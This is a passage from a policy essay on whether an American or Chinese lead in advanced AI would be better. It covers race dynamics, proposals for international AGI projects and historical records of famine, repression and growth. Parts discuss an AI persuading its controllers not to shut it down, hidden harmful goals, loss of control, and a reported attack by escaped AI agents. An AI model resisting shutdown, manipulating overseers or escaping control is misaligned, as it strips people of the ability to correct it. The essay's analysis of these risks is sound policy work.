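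Hinton doubts that an off switch would work, because whoever controlled it would have to resist a system far better than any person at persuasion. The system could tell them, for example, that the electricity would fail and people would starve if they shut it down. This objection applies to American switches too. The party's approach would still have some value against systems that are dangerous but not yet much cleverer than the people watching them.

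Training a model to repeat official falsehoods could plausibly make it better at lying in general, but published tests have not so far shown Chinese models to be unusually good at deception.

Shih himself raises perhaps the most serious objection. When Patel asked why China had kept its strict COVID controls for so long, Shih said the party will accept deaths or slower growth rather than give up some of its power, for instance by letting scientists become more independent. If he is right, its fear of losing power would make it careful about accidents that threaten that power and possibly careless about others. It might act quickly against an AI that organised protests but hide a failure that killed patients, because admitting the failure would embarrass it.

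### Who in China would share the gains

A Chinese software engineer who grew up in a village without electricity might doubt that an American lead would be better. The party that governed during that change has made "common prosperity" an official aim. In a speech that *Qiushi* published in October 2021, Xi said that China should basically achieve it by the middle of the century, with gaps in income and consumption narrowed to a reasonable range. He also said that new technology had some bad effects on jobs and the distribution of income that the government needed to deal with.

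The party can also overrule people who own capital, which may matter a great deal if AI moves most income from workers to owners. In 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. The next year the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. An American government that tried either would have faced lawsuits and lobbying.

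But a government that can take wealth from owners may not share it with everyone else. Shih points out that Chinese banks pay savers only about 1%, while strict limits on moving money abroad leave savers few other choices. The state directs those savings to industries it wants to expand, even if they are unprofitable, so households have in effect been subsidising production. If the party treated AI the same way, output could rise sharply without much of it reaching households.

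Xi's own words give further reason for doubt. In the same speech on common prosperity, he warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and said that China should not set its aims too high or provide excessive social security even when it became richer. His warning would therefore apply even if AI made China rich enough to afford more generous welfare. He also called for progress on a property tax, which would have fallen on people with valuable homes, but the finance ministry put off a wider trial in 2022.

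A defender could answer that Xi was speaking about an economy that needed people to work, and that even a leader who dislikes idleness might change his mind if there were no jobs. The party may have to decide this soon. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a Russian commentary, describes a government plan for AI to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also quotes Chen Deli of DeepSeek, who said in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and that AI companies should warn people which jobs would go first. The commentary treats China's stability as depending on what happens to those workers.

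Until now, Chinese workers have had some protection because the economy needed them and their anger could threaten the party. AI could remove the need for their labour and make protests easier to prevent. Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler who relies on a few thousand officials would then gain little by spending money on a billion other people. Those people also could not vote to demand that spending.

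The reply is that if AI made the economy dozens of times larger, as in the example from Bostrom and colleagues, the party could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny share of output and without giving up any power. Americans would have votes, but the United States has long been the world's largest economy and still leaves many of its people poor. On material support alone, a Chinese government might do as well as an American one or better. But it would be much less likely to give people a say in how the system worked, and if officials could stop payments to their critics, the payments would become a means of control.

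### What China offers other countries

China's government says it wants to share AI with foreigners as well. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI and for developing countries to have a greater say in its governance. It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The action plan that China issued in July 2025 adds proposals to help poorer countries build computing infrastructure and train people, to share open-source technology and to assess risks. According to Geopolitechs (2025), Premier Li Qiang gave a speech about treating AI as a public good on the day the plan was issued, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai.

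These proposals would make AI more inclusive in one sense, by giving more influence to governments that now have little. But they promise rights to states, and respect for sovereignty would also protect a government that used AI against its own people. They do not oblige China to let foreign inspectors stop a dangerous Chinese project or to give away any particular share of its gains. They also suit a country that is behind in AI. In his July 2026 speech calling for human control, Xi criticised governments that overstretch the idea of national security, which Mint read as an attack on American chip controls.

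Many Chinese companies already share something valuable by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Reuters reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used one from the Chinese company Z.AI to investigate an attack by escaped OpenAI agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. Open release is generous but not necessarily careful, because it can also give anyone dangerous abilities. It also helps companies that are behind win users, so it would be much stronger evidence of a wish to share if they kept releasing their best models after taking the lead.

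China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq. Chinese leaders say that China will never seek hegemony, however strong it becomes. Critics of American foreign policy often cite this contrast in the two countries' records as a reason to be less afraid of a Chinese lead in AI. They can add that American interventions have continued under presidents of both parties, so a change of president might not end them.

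China may have avoided large wars since 1979 only because it was weak. Its neighbours include nuclear powers and American allies, and for much of this period its armed forces could not have fought far from home. Suppose a peaceful China would have had a 90% chance of avoiding large wars, and an ambitious but outmatched one a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that China is peaceful only from 50% to 60%.

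It is hard to explain China's restraint by weakness alone, because China has become far stronger since the 1990s without starting such a war. But other countries could still have done it serious harm if it had. A decisive lead in AI would remove that deterrent, and China has never had so large an advantage over the rest of the world.

### Telling fear of AI from care for people

A government that fears losing control of AI and one that cares about its people would both stop a system that refused orders, but the one that cares about its people would also set limits on a system that obeyed. If the party wants only control, it would have no reason for caution once AI obeyed, and it would have a better tool for watching and punishing people, as it already watches the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Hinton told Zhao that AI makes it very easy for a government to suppress dissent, and he said this was true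 of both China and the United States.

The government's response to harms that do not threaten its rule also helps show how careful it is. Chan notes that Chinese regulators worry about chatbots that make people psychologically dependent or endanger children, and that they limit how humanlike chatbots can be. This counts somewhat in the party's favour, though it may also fear angry parents. It would be stronger evidence if officials recalled a profitable medical AI system because it was harming poor patients in remote villages, who were unlikely to protest, and then published what had gone wrong.

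The clearest evidence would be the party giving up some of its power to protect people. It could let engineers report accidents to the public without punishment, or allow independent unions to bargain over the jobs that AI replaces. It could also guarantee every citizen an income that courts would enforce, even for people who had called for the party's removal. A government that only wanted to prevent unrest might pay the same amount, but it would keep the power to stop the payments.

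## The case against backing any single government

Supporters of an American lead and defenders of China's government both assume that the winner's character would shape how it used transformative AI. Some writers doubt this because they think so much power would make almost any government behave the same way, or would destroy whatever had made it worth backing. Others argue that the race to get ahead is more dangerous than a victory for the wrong side.

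### Why strong states might behave alike

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives the best-known argument that a state's type of government hardly affects how it treats other states. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that no higher authority protects states from one another, that every great power can hurt the others, and that none can be sure what the others intend. He also assumes that great powers want above all to survive and act rationally to do so. He concludes that a state is safest when it is much stronger than its rivals, so it gathers power whenever the drawbacks are acceptable. In his theory, Germany's strength in 1905 mattered much more than whether it was a democracy or an autocracy.

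Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world, mainly because armies struggle to cross oceans and conquer other great powers. He allowed one exception, a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. A decisive lead in AI would give a state a similar advantage. On his theory, either an American president or a Chinese leader with such a lead would use it to make sure that nobody could threaten their country again, and would call this self-defence.

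The theory is less helpful once the contest is over. It explains harsh behaviour by fear, and a state that nobody could threaten would have little to fear. Its rulers could do more or less what they liked, so their values, and any remaining checks on them, might matter more than before. The theory also covers only relations between states, so it gives no reason to expect the American and Chinese governments to treat their own people alike. It is a good reason to distrust any government's promises during a race, but who wins could still matter.

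### What a secret race could do to a democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race, partly because winning would endanger democracy at home. If an AI could overpower every foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their fellow citizens. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of one company, one project leader or one part of the security services.

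A democracy would be safer if its AI put constitutional principles above orders from the people in charge, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But someone has to decide what those principles are and who may interpret them, which takes political philosophy and public debate as well as engineering. An AI race leaves little time for that debate, and secrecy keeps the public out of it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that liberal democracy would probably not survive an American victory in such a race, and that racing therefore undermines the argument that it would be better for America to win.

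The two governments still differ, because an American project would start with courts and a Congress that might resist, whereas power in China is already concentrated in the party. The argument is also weaker against a slower, more open programme. But it is a reason to doubt that beating China would by itself preserve American democracy.

### How a race could end in disaster for both sides

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, thinks an AI race would probably have no human winner. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) is his reply to Dario Amodei's proposal that democracies secure a lead in AI and use it to achieve military superiority. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides would lose terribly if either finished it.

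He reasons that people are closer to building AI that matches them at nearly every mental task than to knowing how to control it. If democracies race, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety precautions. He complains that most alignment work trains models not to say harmful things rather than not to have harmful goals, which could produce a model whose harmful goals are hidden. He also doubts companies that claim to have a secret plan for control. A company with such a plan would have every reason to publish it, because if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner's AI were safe.

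Tegmark is very confident that control will come too late, and his argument would be much weaker if alignment turned out to be easy. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes less. If superintelligence could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, however likely that loss was. For one state to gain such a large lead, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage should therefore also expect it to be especially dangerous to build.

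A race could also start a war before anyone had won the race. A nuclear-armed government might attack data centres and chip factories if it thought a rival's AI would soon be able to stop it from retaliating. It might begin with cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no need to race against it. America might hide its project, but a project of that size would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and hiring. China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be very close and America would have no time to spare for safety.

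*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that governments cannot count AI as they count missiles or planes, so each side could go to war thinking it was stronger. Governments might also hand more nuclear decisions to machines in order to act faster. Even an unfounded fear that AI could find hidden submarines might make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis.

But the paper also gives reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a research programme that looks harmless. The danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself month by month, or if there were a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

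The paper's other main claim is that China is not clearly racing to build superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that it is comes almost entirely from people and companies connected with the United States. If China is not racing, an American sprint could prompt it to start. The evidence on China is mixed, however, since Xi Jinping may want to win the technological competition, as Victor Shih believes, even if he is not aiming for superintelligence.

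### When a better chance of winning is worth the risk

Someone who strongly prefers one government could admit all these dangers and still want it to race. Whether that makes sense depends on how much danger the race adds. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Let p be the chance that country A leads and c the chance that people keep control of the AI. The future is worth 0.8 if A leads, 0.5 if its rival B leads, and nothing if people lose control. The expected value is

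c × [0.8p + 0.5(1 − p)].

If p is 0.6 and c is 0.7, this comes to 0.7 × 0.68, or 0.476. Suppose racing raises A's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.7. The part in brackets rises to 0.71, so the expected value stays the same if c falls to 0.476/0.71, or about 0.67. A fall of only about 3 percentage points in the chance of control therefore cancels a 10-point gain in A's chance of leading.

| Change to the example | Fall in the chance of control that cancels the gain |
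|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| B's victory is worth 0.7 | 0.9 points |
| B's victory is worth 0.2 | 6.8 points |
| B's victory is worth nothing | 10.0 points |
| Racing raises A's chance to 0.9 | 8.2 points |
| The chance of control starts at 0.5 | 2.1 points |
| The chance of control starts at 0.95 | 4.0 points |

The limit on how much extra danger A should accept depends most on how good B's victory would be. Almost any extra danger makes racing a mistake if B's victory would be nearly as good as A's, but A can accept a good deal of danger to prevent a victory as bad as losing control. The effect of racing on A's chances matters next most. The starting chance of control matters less, although someone who thinks control is hard will probably also expect haste to do more damage. Any risk of war lowers the limit too. In the first case, a 2% chance of a war that ruined everything would reduce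 it from 3 points to about 1.6.

Nobody knows how much racing would lower the chance of control. If the true figure were 5 points, racing would be wrong in the first case but right for someone who gave B's victory a value of 0.2. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about racing, because one fears the rival government more. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the real disagreement, and suspected that Amodei puts the risk of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, well above the 5–25% chance he gives to an AI catastrophe.

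Governments may also fear a rival's victory more than their citizens should. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it. America also counts Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. But people in Brazil or Kenya would share a risk of extinction so that America could avoid being dominated. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the atomic bomb project, considered whether a test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

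### Whether each side would stop if the other did

The calculation treats B's behaviour as fixed, but B may be racing only because A is. Katzke and Futerman think America and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it would get 10 instead of 2.

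A country does not need to be certain that its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself. If r is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10r on average and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so holding back is better whenever r is more than one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is 2 here. If that value were 9, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were 11, the country should race whatever its rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

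Supporters of a democratic lead often seem to value winning alone very highly. Amodei hoped that it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman value it little because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Their dilemma therefore depends on these fears and gives no independent reason to share them. Still, it shows that anyone who does share them should try hard to reach an agreement before joining a race.

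An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. The triple-risk paper argues that inspectors could check for a superintelligence project without learning too many military secrets, because the project would need enormous data centres and would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. That seems optimistic if superintelligence develops from the general-purpose models that companies already sell. The paper also predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so checks on data centres may work only for a time.

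Sharing methods for keeping AI safe would help even without an agreement, and each government has a reason to do it because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that made it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt AI safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. The standards would allow "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as designing drugs. Companies could build more general AI only after showing with numbers that they could control it, much as engineers must show that a nuclear reactor is extremely unlikely to melt down. But he would then have America and China jointly force these standards on the rest of the world. This approach might be careful,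 but other countries would have no more say than they would under a single winner.

### The reply that a lead buys time

Supporters of competition can cite Aschenbrenner's argument that a country far ahead has time to pause and make its AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that, for his plan to work, America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules without too great a sacrifice. America would also have to want those rules, and the paper argues that the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

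A lead long enough to allow a pause might also be the most likely to provoke an attack, since China would no longer expect to catch up. Part of the lead would also have come from hurrying, which makes people cut corners that they later need time to fix. Slowing a rival down through chip controls would avoid the problems caused by hurrying but not the risk of attack.

The reply is still partly right. If A would be more careful, control is more likely when A leads, and the calculation above should include that. Suppose the chance of control is 0.75 if A leads and 0.625 if B does, which still averages 0.7. Racing to raise A's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.7 would then be worthwhile unless it cut both chances of control by more than about 5.6%, which is a fall from 0.75 to about 0.71 in A's case. In the original example the limit was about 4.2%. A's greater care therefore makes racing somewhat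 easier to justify, but a modest amount of extra danger would still outweigh the benefit.

### A project shared between governments

Some people who accept the need for a lead want a group of countries to hold it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build human-level AI could gradually become a world government, because its AI might advance too quickly for anyone else to compete. Its preferred safeguard is a coalition of democracies that would run the project under temporary rules, give other countries large benefits and make credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

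*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how such a coalition might operate. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the rest are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

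Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Other countries that stopped too would receive cheap but restricted access, a share in the project and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them, so it could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore stop the United States from deploying a system, and the United States could block anything the others wanted. Each founder would also have switches that could shut down the data centres, and part of the key to the encrypted models.

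MacAskill thinks such a coalition is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, because every member would demand safeguards against the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If one in ten did, independently of one another, the chance that at least five of the nine founders had such leaders at once would be about one in 1,100. One ambitious American president could still be dangerous, because half the data centres would be in the United States. The safeguards would depend on whether the switches worked while American troops surrounded the buildings, and MacAskill admits that America might refuse to have such switches.

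A joint project would also concentrate power by design. If it went wrong, no other country would have comparable AI to resist it. Most of humanity would have little or no vote, which MacAskill calls unjust but perhaps unavoidable. Admitting more countries would give more people a voice but would bring in autocracies, which might want to use the AI to control their own citizens. The founding countries could also become less democratic after joining.

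China might refuse to join or to stop its own work. It could see an American majority backed by America's allies as much like an American project, which could provoke the same race or attack. MacAskill prefers his plan to a project led by the United Nations, which he thinks is less feasible and more likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments. He accepts, however, that a UN project would be more likely to include China. Getting great powers to share control of a dangerous technology is hard in any case, as the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control suggests.

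MacAskill would have the project spend perhaps three to ten times as much computing power on training as anyone otherwise would, so that it could get far enough ahead to pause. This would bring advanced AI sooner, and it would allow more caution only if members used the lead to slow down. The project could also lose its lead by making decisions too slowly, or let the AI escape through incompetence. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a repost of the same note, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the plan since he first drafted it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only gradually and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

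Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a more modest plan. When AI passed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced work for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. This would not require a joint project first, but a month is very short for negotiating treaties, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce them.

### Rivals in balance and countries in between

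Another possibility is to stop any government from getting a decisive lead. If America and China both had powerful AI, neither could simply give orders to the rest of the world. Smaller countries could turn to one when the other treated them badly, as many did during the Cold War. The main attraction of this arrangement is that it does not depend on trusting either government.

But a balance might push both of them into choices that neither wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a huge change that competition brought about without anyone choosing it. With AI, each government might hand more decisions to machines because the other had, until people in neither country were really in charge. Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent such a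 future. Two hostile powers would have neither of the first two, so they would need technology that made defence much easier than attack. A balance could also collapse if one country's AI suddenly began to improve faster.

Countries outside the contest could try to improve their position by acting together. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) says that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. But some of these countries have considerable influence over the chip supply. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts and materials. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies could form a coalition first and then negotiate with America. They could offer money, researchers and secure supplies, or threaten to withhold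 chipmaking equipment and close their markets to American AI.

Such a coalition could ask for much less than equal control, such as advance warning of dangerous tests, the right to send inspectors, and a veto over a few irreversible decisions. These concessions would give more people a say and might make the project more careful, even if America kept most of the power.

Some of the coalition's possible threats would make the world more dangerous, though. MacAskill mentions selling models to China or building a rival system while cutting corners on safety, either of which would speed up the race that the coalition wanted to prevent. America could also retaliate against allies that depend on it for defence, or offer one member a private deal.

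The coalition would have to form early, because its influence depends on America needing its machines, money and workers, and very advanced AI might help America replace all of them. But MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to create a joint project if America's political leaders see an extremely fast leap in AI as a real possibility, and he thinks those leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. If they changed their minds only after the leap had begun, America might no longer need the Dutch machines enough to bargain for them.

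## How governments of different kinds have treated their own people

A government can most easily help or harm the people it rules, so its record with them is a natural test of whether accountable government is better. Accountable governments have rarely let their voters starve or killed them in large numbers. Their advantage in health and income is smaller and less certain, and people who could not vote have often not shared in it.

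### Famine

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He based this on a comparison of cases, not a statistical test. India had famines under British rule until 1943 and none once it had a multiparty democracy, while Botswana and Zimbabwe fed their people through severe droughts in the early 1980s. Famine mainly kills the very poor, and a government can usually save them by paying them for public work so that they can buy food. Rulers do not go hungry, but elections and a free press give them a reason to prevent famine.

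The Bengal famine of 1943 shows that press coverage can change how a government treats the people it rules. According to Daily Maverick, Britain controlled newspapers so tightly that even Parliament did not know what was happening. The British stopped exporting food and provided free meals only after Ian Stephens, editor of *The Statesman* in Calcutta, published graphic reports.

In 1958, at the start of China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's government forced peasants into large communes and moved many of them from farming to construction and steelmaking. Local officials, eager to please, reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who might agree. The economist Amartya Sen writes that the government kept to its policies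 for three years, while famine killed nearly 30 million people, because China had no opposition parties or free press to challenge them.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths. It found that death rates were higher in areas that grew more food per person, so bad weather alone cannot explain the deaths. The state took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive areas and did not take less when the real harvest was poor.

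Whether Sen's rule holds depends partly on what counts as a substantial famine. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) tested the rule against the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, when India was already a democracy.

Poverty can also kill slowly. The Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that Chinese life expectancy had risen much more than India's before the reforms of 1979, to nearly 70. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year in the mid-1980s if India had had China's death rate. At that rate, India had as many excess deaths every eight years as China had in the famine. Journalists and opposition politicians are good at drawing attention to a sudden disaster, but they may come to see poor people dying of ordinary illnesses as normal.

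### Mass killing and repression

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed about 2 million of these deaths to democracies, and nearly all of those victims were foreigners. Historians dispute many of his totals, especially his 62 million for the Soviet Union, but halving all his figures for dictatorships would still leave an enormous difference. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70% of the deaths, however, so most dictatorships killed far fewer people than these three.

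Comparisons are fairer between governments in similar crises. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. After allowing for other risks, such as an earlier genocide or an ideology that excluded some groups, she found that autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit such killings.

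Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) studied more common kinds of repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, in 147 countries from 1976 to 1996. A country's level of democracy made no measurable difference until it was near the top of the scale. A government that holds elections but faces few other checks may therefore treat dissidents much as a dictatorship does. Part of the link between democracy and mild government is true by definition, because several measures of democracy include civil liberties. This is less of a problem in studies of mass killing.

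India and China both sterilised people by force or under pressure to slow population growth. In 1975 Indira Gandhi, India's elected prime minister, suspended civil liberties, censored the press and jailed her opponents. Her government then sterilised about eight million people in one year, many of them against their will. Indian voters could punish the abuse only because Gandhi called an election in 1977. She lost, and the next government abandoned compulsion. China sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone and kept its one-child policy until 2015.

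### Income and child deaths

Democracies are also richer and healthier on average. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counts 122 changes to democracy and 71 away from it.

| Average across countries and years | Not democratic | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person, in 2000 dollars | $2,074 | $8,149 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 77 | 33 |
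| Secondary-school enrolment | 45% | 76% |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 15% | 20% |

These averages do not show that democracy makes people richer or healthier, since rich countries may simply be more likely to be democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at how each country changed when its regime did. They also had to allow for the fact that dictatorships often fall during recessions, which makes new democracies look poor at first. Their main equation was

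y(t) = bD(t) + g₁y(t−1) + g₂y(t−2) + g₃y(t−3) + g₄y(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error,

where y is the logarithm of output per person and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. They estimated that democracy raises output by about 0.79% at first (this is b). Most of each year's gain carries over into the next, because the four g terms add up to 0.963. The total gain therefore grows towards 0.79/(1 − 0.963), or about 21%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 35%. Two other methods, one of which used regional waves of democratisation, gave similar results. The gain takes time, however. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years but are about 20% richer after 25.

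Some later estimates are smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found that it averaged about 10% in the long run. Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, found that democracy has slowed growth in this century, and suggested that populist governments had weakened trade and investment.

In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) showed by simulation that it is hard to tell whether democracy makes countries richer when there are so few countries to compare. He randomly matched the economic histories of real countries with the political histories of others, added a known effect of democracy, and checked how often a standard method detected it. The method was reliable only if democracy made countries at least 16% richer. When he analysed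 the real data in many plausible ways, the average estimate was about 9%. Researchers could therefore easily miss a real effect of that size, and any statistically significant estimate would tend to overstate it.

Growth might matter less if AI made every leading country rich. What poor people received would then matter more, and child deaths measure that better than average income does. The V-Dem Institute (2023), a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, reports that democracy does not generally reduce economic inequality.

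*Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kudamatsu, 2007) used surveys of mothers in 28 African countries, 11 of which became democratic in the 1990s. Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratization, so differences between families could not explain the result. Infant deaths fell by 18% in this early version of the paper and by about 12% in the published one, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025). The fall was larger among babies whose mothers had no education or did not share the former dictator's ethnicity. Kudamatsu found no such fall where a dictator held multiparty elections and won.

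The results are less encouraging worldwide. Ramos, Flores and Ross (2020), in *Where has democracy helped the poor?*, compared child deaths after 61 transitions to democracy with the number expected if each country had continued on its earlier path. The average effect was close to zero. Deaths were lower than expected in 21 countries and higher in eight, and the other 32 showed no measurable change. Madagascar had 29% fewer child deaths than expected, and Chile had almost 50% more. The Chilean figure assumes that the rapid progress made under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship would otherwise have continued.

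### Regime type and state capacity

If a rich democracy has more clinics than a poor dictatorship, the way each chooses its leaders may not be the only reason. Researchers measure regime type by asking whether elections decide who governs, who may vote, and whether the press and opposition are free. They measure state capacity by asking whether a government can do things such as collect taxes, keep order and run a competent civil service. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman (2021) combined 21 indicators of state capacity into one score. Regime type and state capacity are hard to separate in practice, since experts may rate a civil service highly partly because it obeys the law.

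Gerring, Knutsen and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Democracy and Human Development*, tracked infant deaths in about 150 countries from 1900. They found no robust link between infant deaths and broad measures of democracy, but deaths were lower in countries with more electoral competition. This link was about a quarter weaker when they held income constant, and about half as strong in a smaller group of countries when they also allowed for urbanisation, fertility, growth, war and corruption (a rough sign of low state capacity). But holding income constant may hide part of democracy's effect if democracy improves health by making countries richer.

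Elections may not be the only part of democracy that matters. *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2024) traces democracy's effect on growth to underlying institutions that shape the extent of the market, people's incentives and opportunities, and the distribution of political power. Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley (2017) argue that free media help democratic governments deliver life-saving assistance to poor children.

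State capacity did not explain why democracy helped children in only some of the countries that Ramos and colleagues studied. Capacity seems to matter more for AIDS. In a study that Democracy Action Lab summarises, Theodora-Ismene Gizelis (2009) found fewer new cases where states were more capable, and found that strong democracies and strong autocracies both did better than regimes in between. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) likewise found that hybrid regimes, those between democracy and autocracy, reduce output per person by about 20%. A democracy that loses some of its checks might therefore do worse than people would expect of a country that still holds elections.

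Governments of every kind faced COVID-19 at about the same time. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, are a better basis for comparing them than reported deaths, because some governments hid deaths and others did too little testing. Elvis Kim (2025; also summarised by Democracy Action Lab) linked liberal democracy to 1.145 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. He thought democracies that coordinated well across regions and levels of government had saved the most lives.

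That effect is small compared with the differences among democracies. New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the United States had recorded more than 1.1 million COVID deaths by mid-2023, or over 330 per 100,000 people.

China kept Covid deaths very low for almost three years, but lifted its controls abruptly in December 2022, when many old people still lacked enough vaccine doses. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate that about 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in two months than normally would have. This is about 130 per 100,000 of the whole population, well below the American toll. On these figures, China protected a larger share of its people than the United States did, but was much less open about the deaths.

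### China's escape from poverty

The strongest evidence in favour of China's government is the fall in poverty since 1978. By the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day, about 88% of Chinese people were poor in 1981 and less than 1% in 2015. The number of poor people fell by close to 800 million over four decades, almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. Output per person grew more than twentyfold between 1978 and 2018.

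Some of China's economic growth was recovery from the Communist Party's own earlier policies, and peasants deserve some of the credit because they began dividing up communal land before the government allowed it. But recovery alone would not have lasted forty years, and many other poor countries have grown much more slowly.

South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast under dictatorships, and both began to democratize in 1987. Growth later slowed, as it usually does when countries become richer, but South Korea's output per person has more than quadrupled since 1987. In 2023 both produced more than $30,000 per person, compared with about $13,000 in China. Their history shows that a country can grow quickly under a dictatorship and go on to become rich as a democracy. It does not show that democracy would have made China richer, because South Korea and Taiwan started growing earlier.

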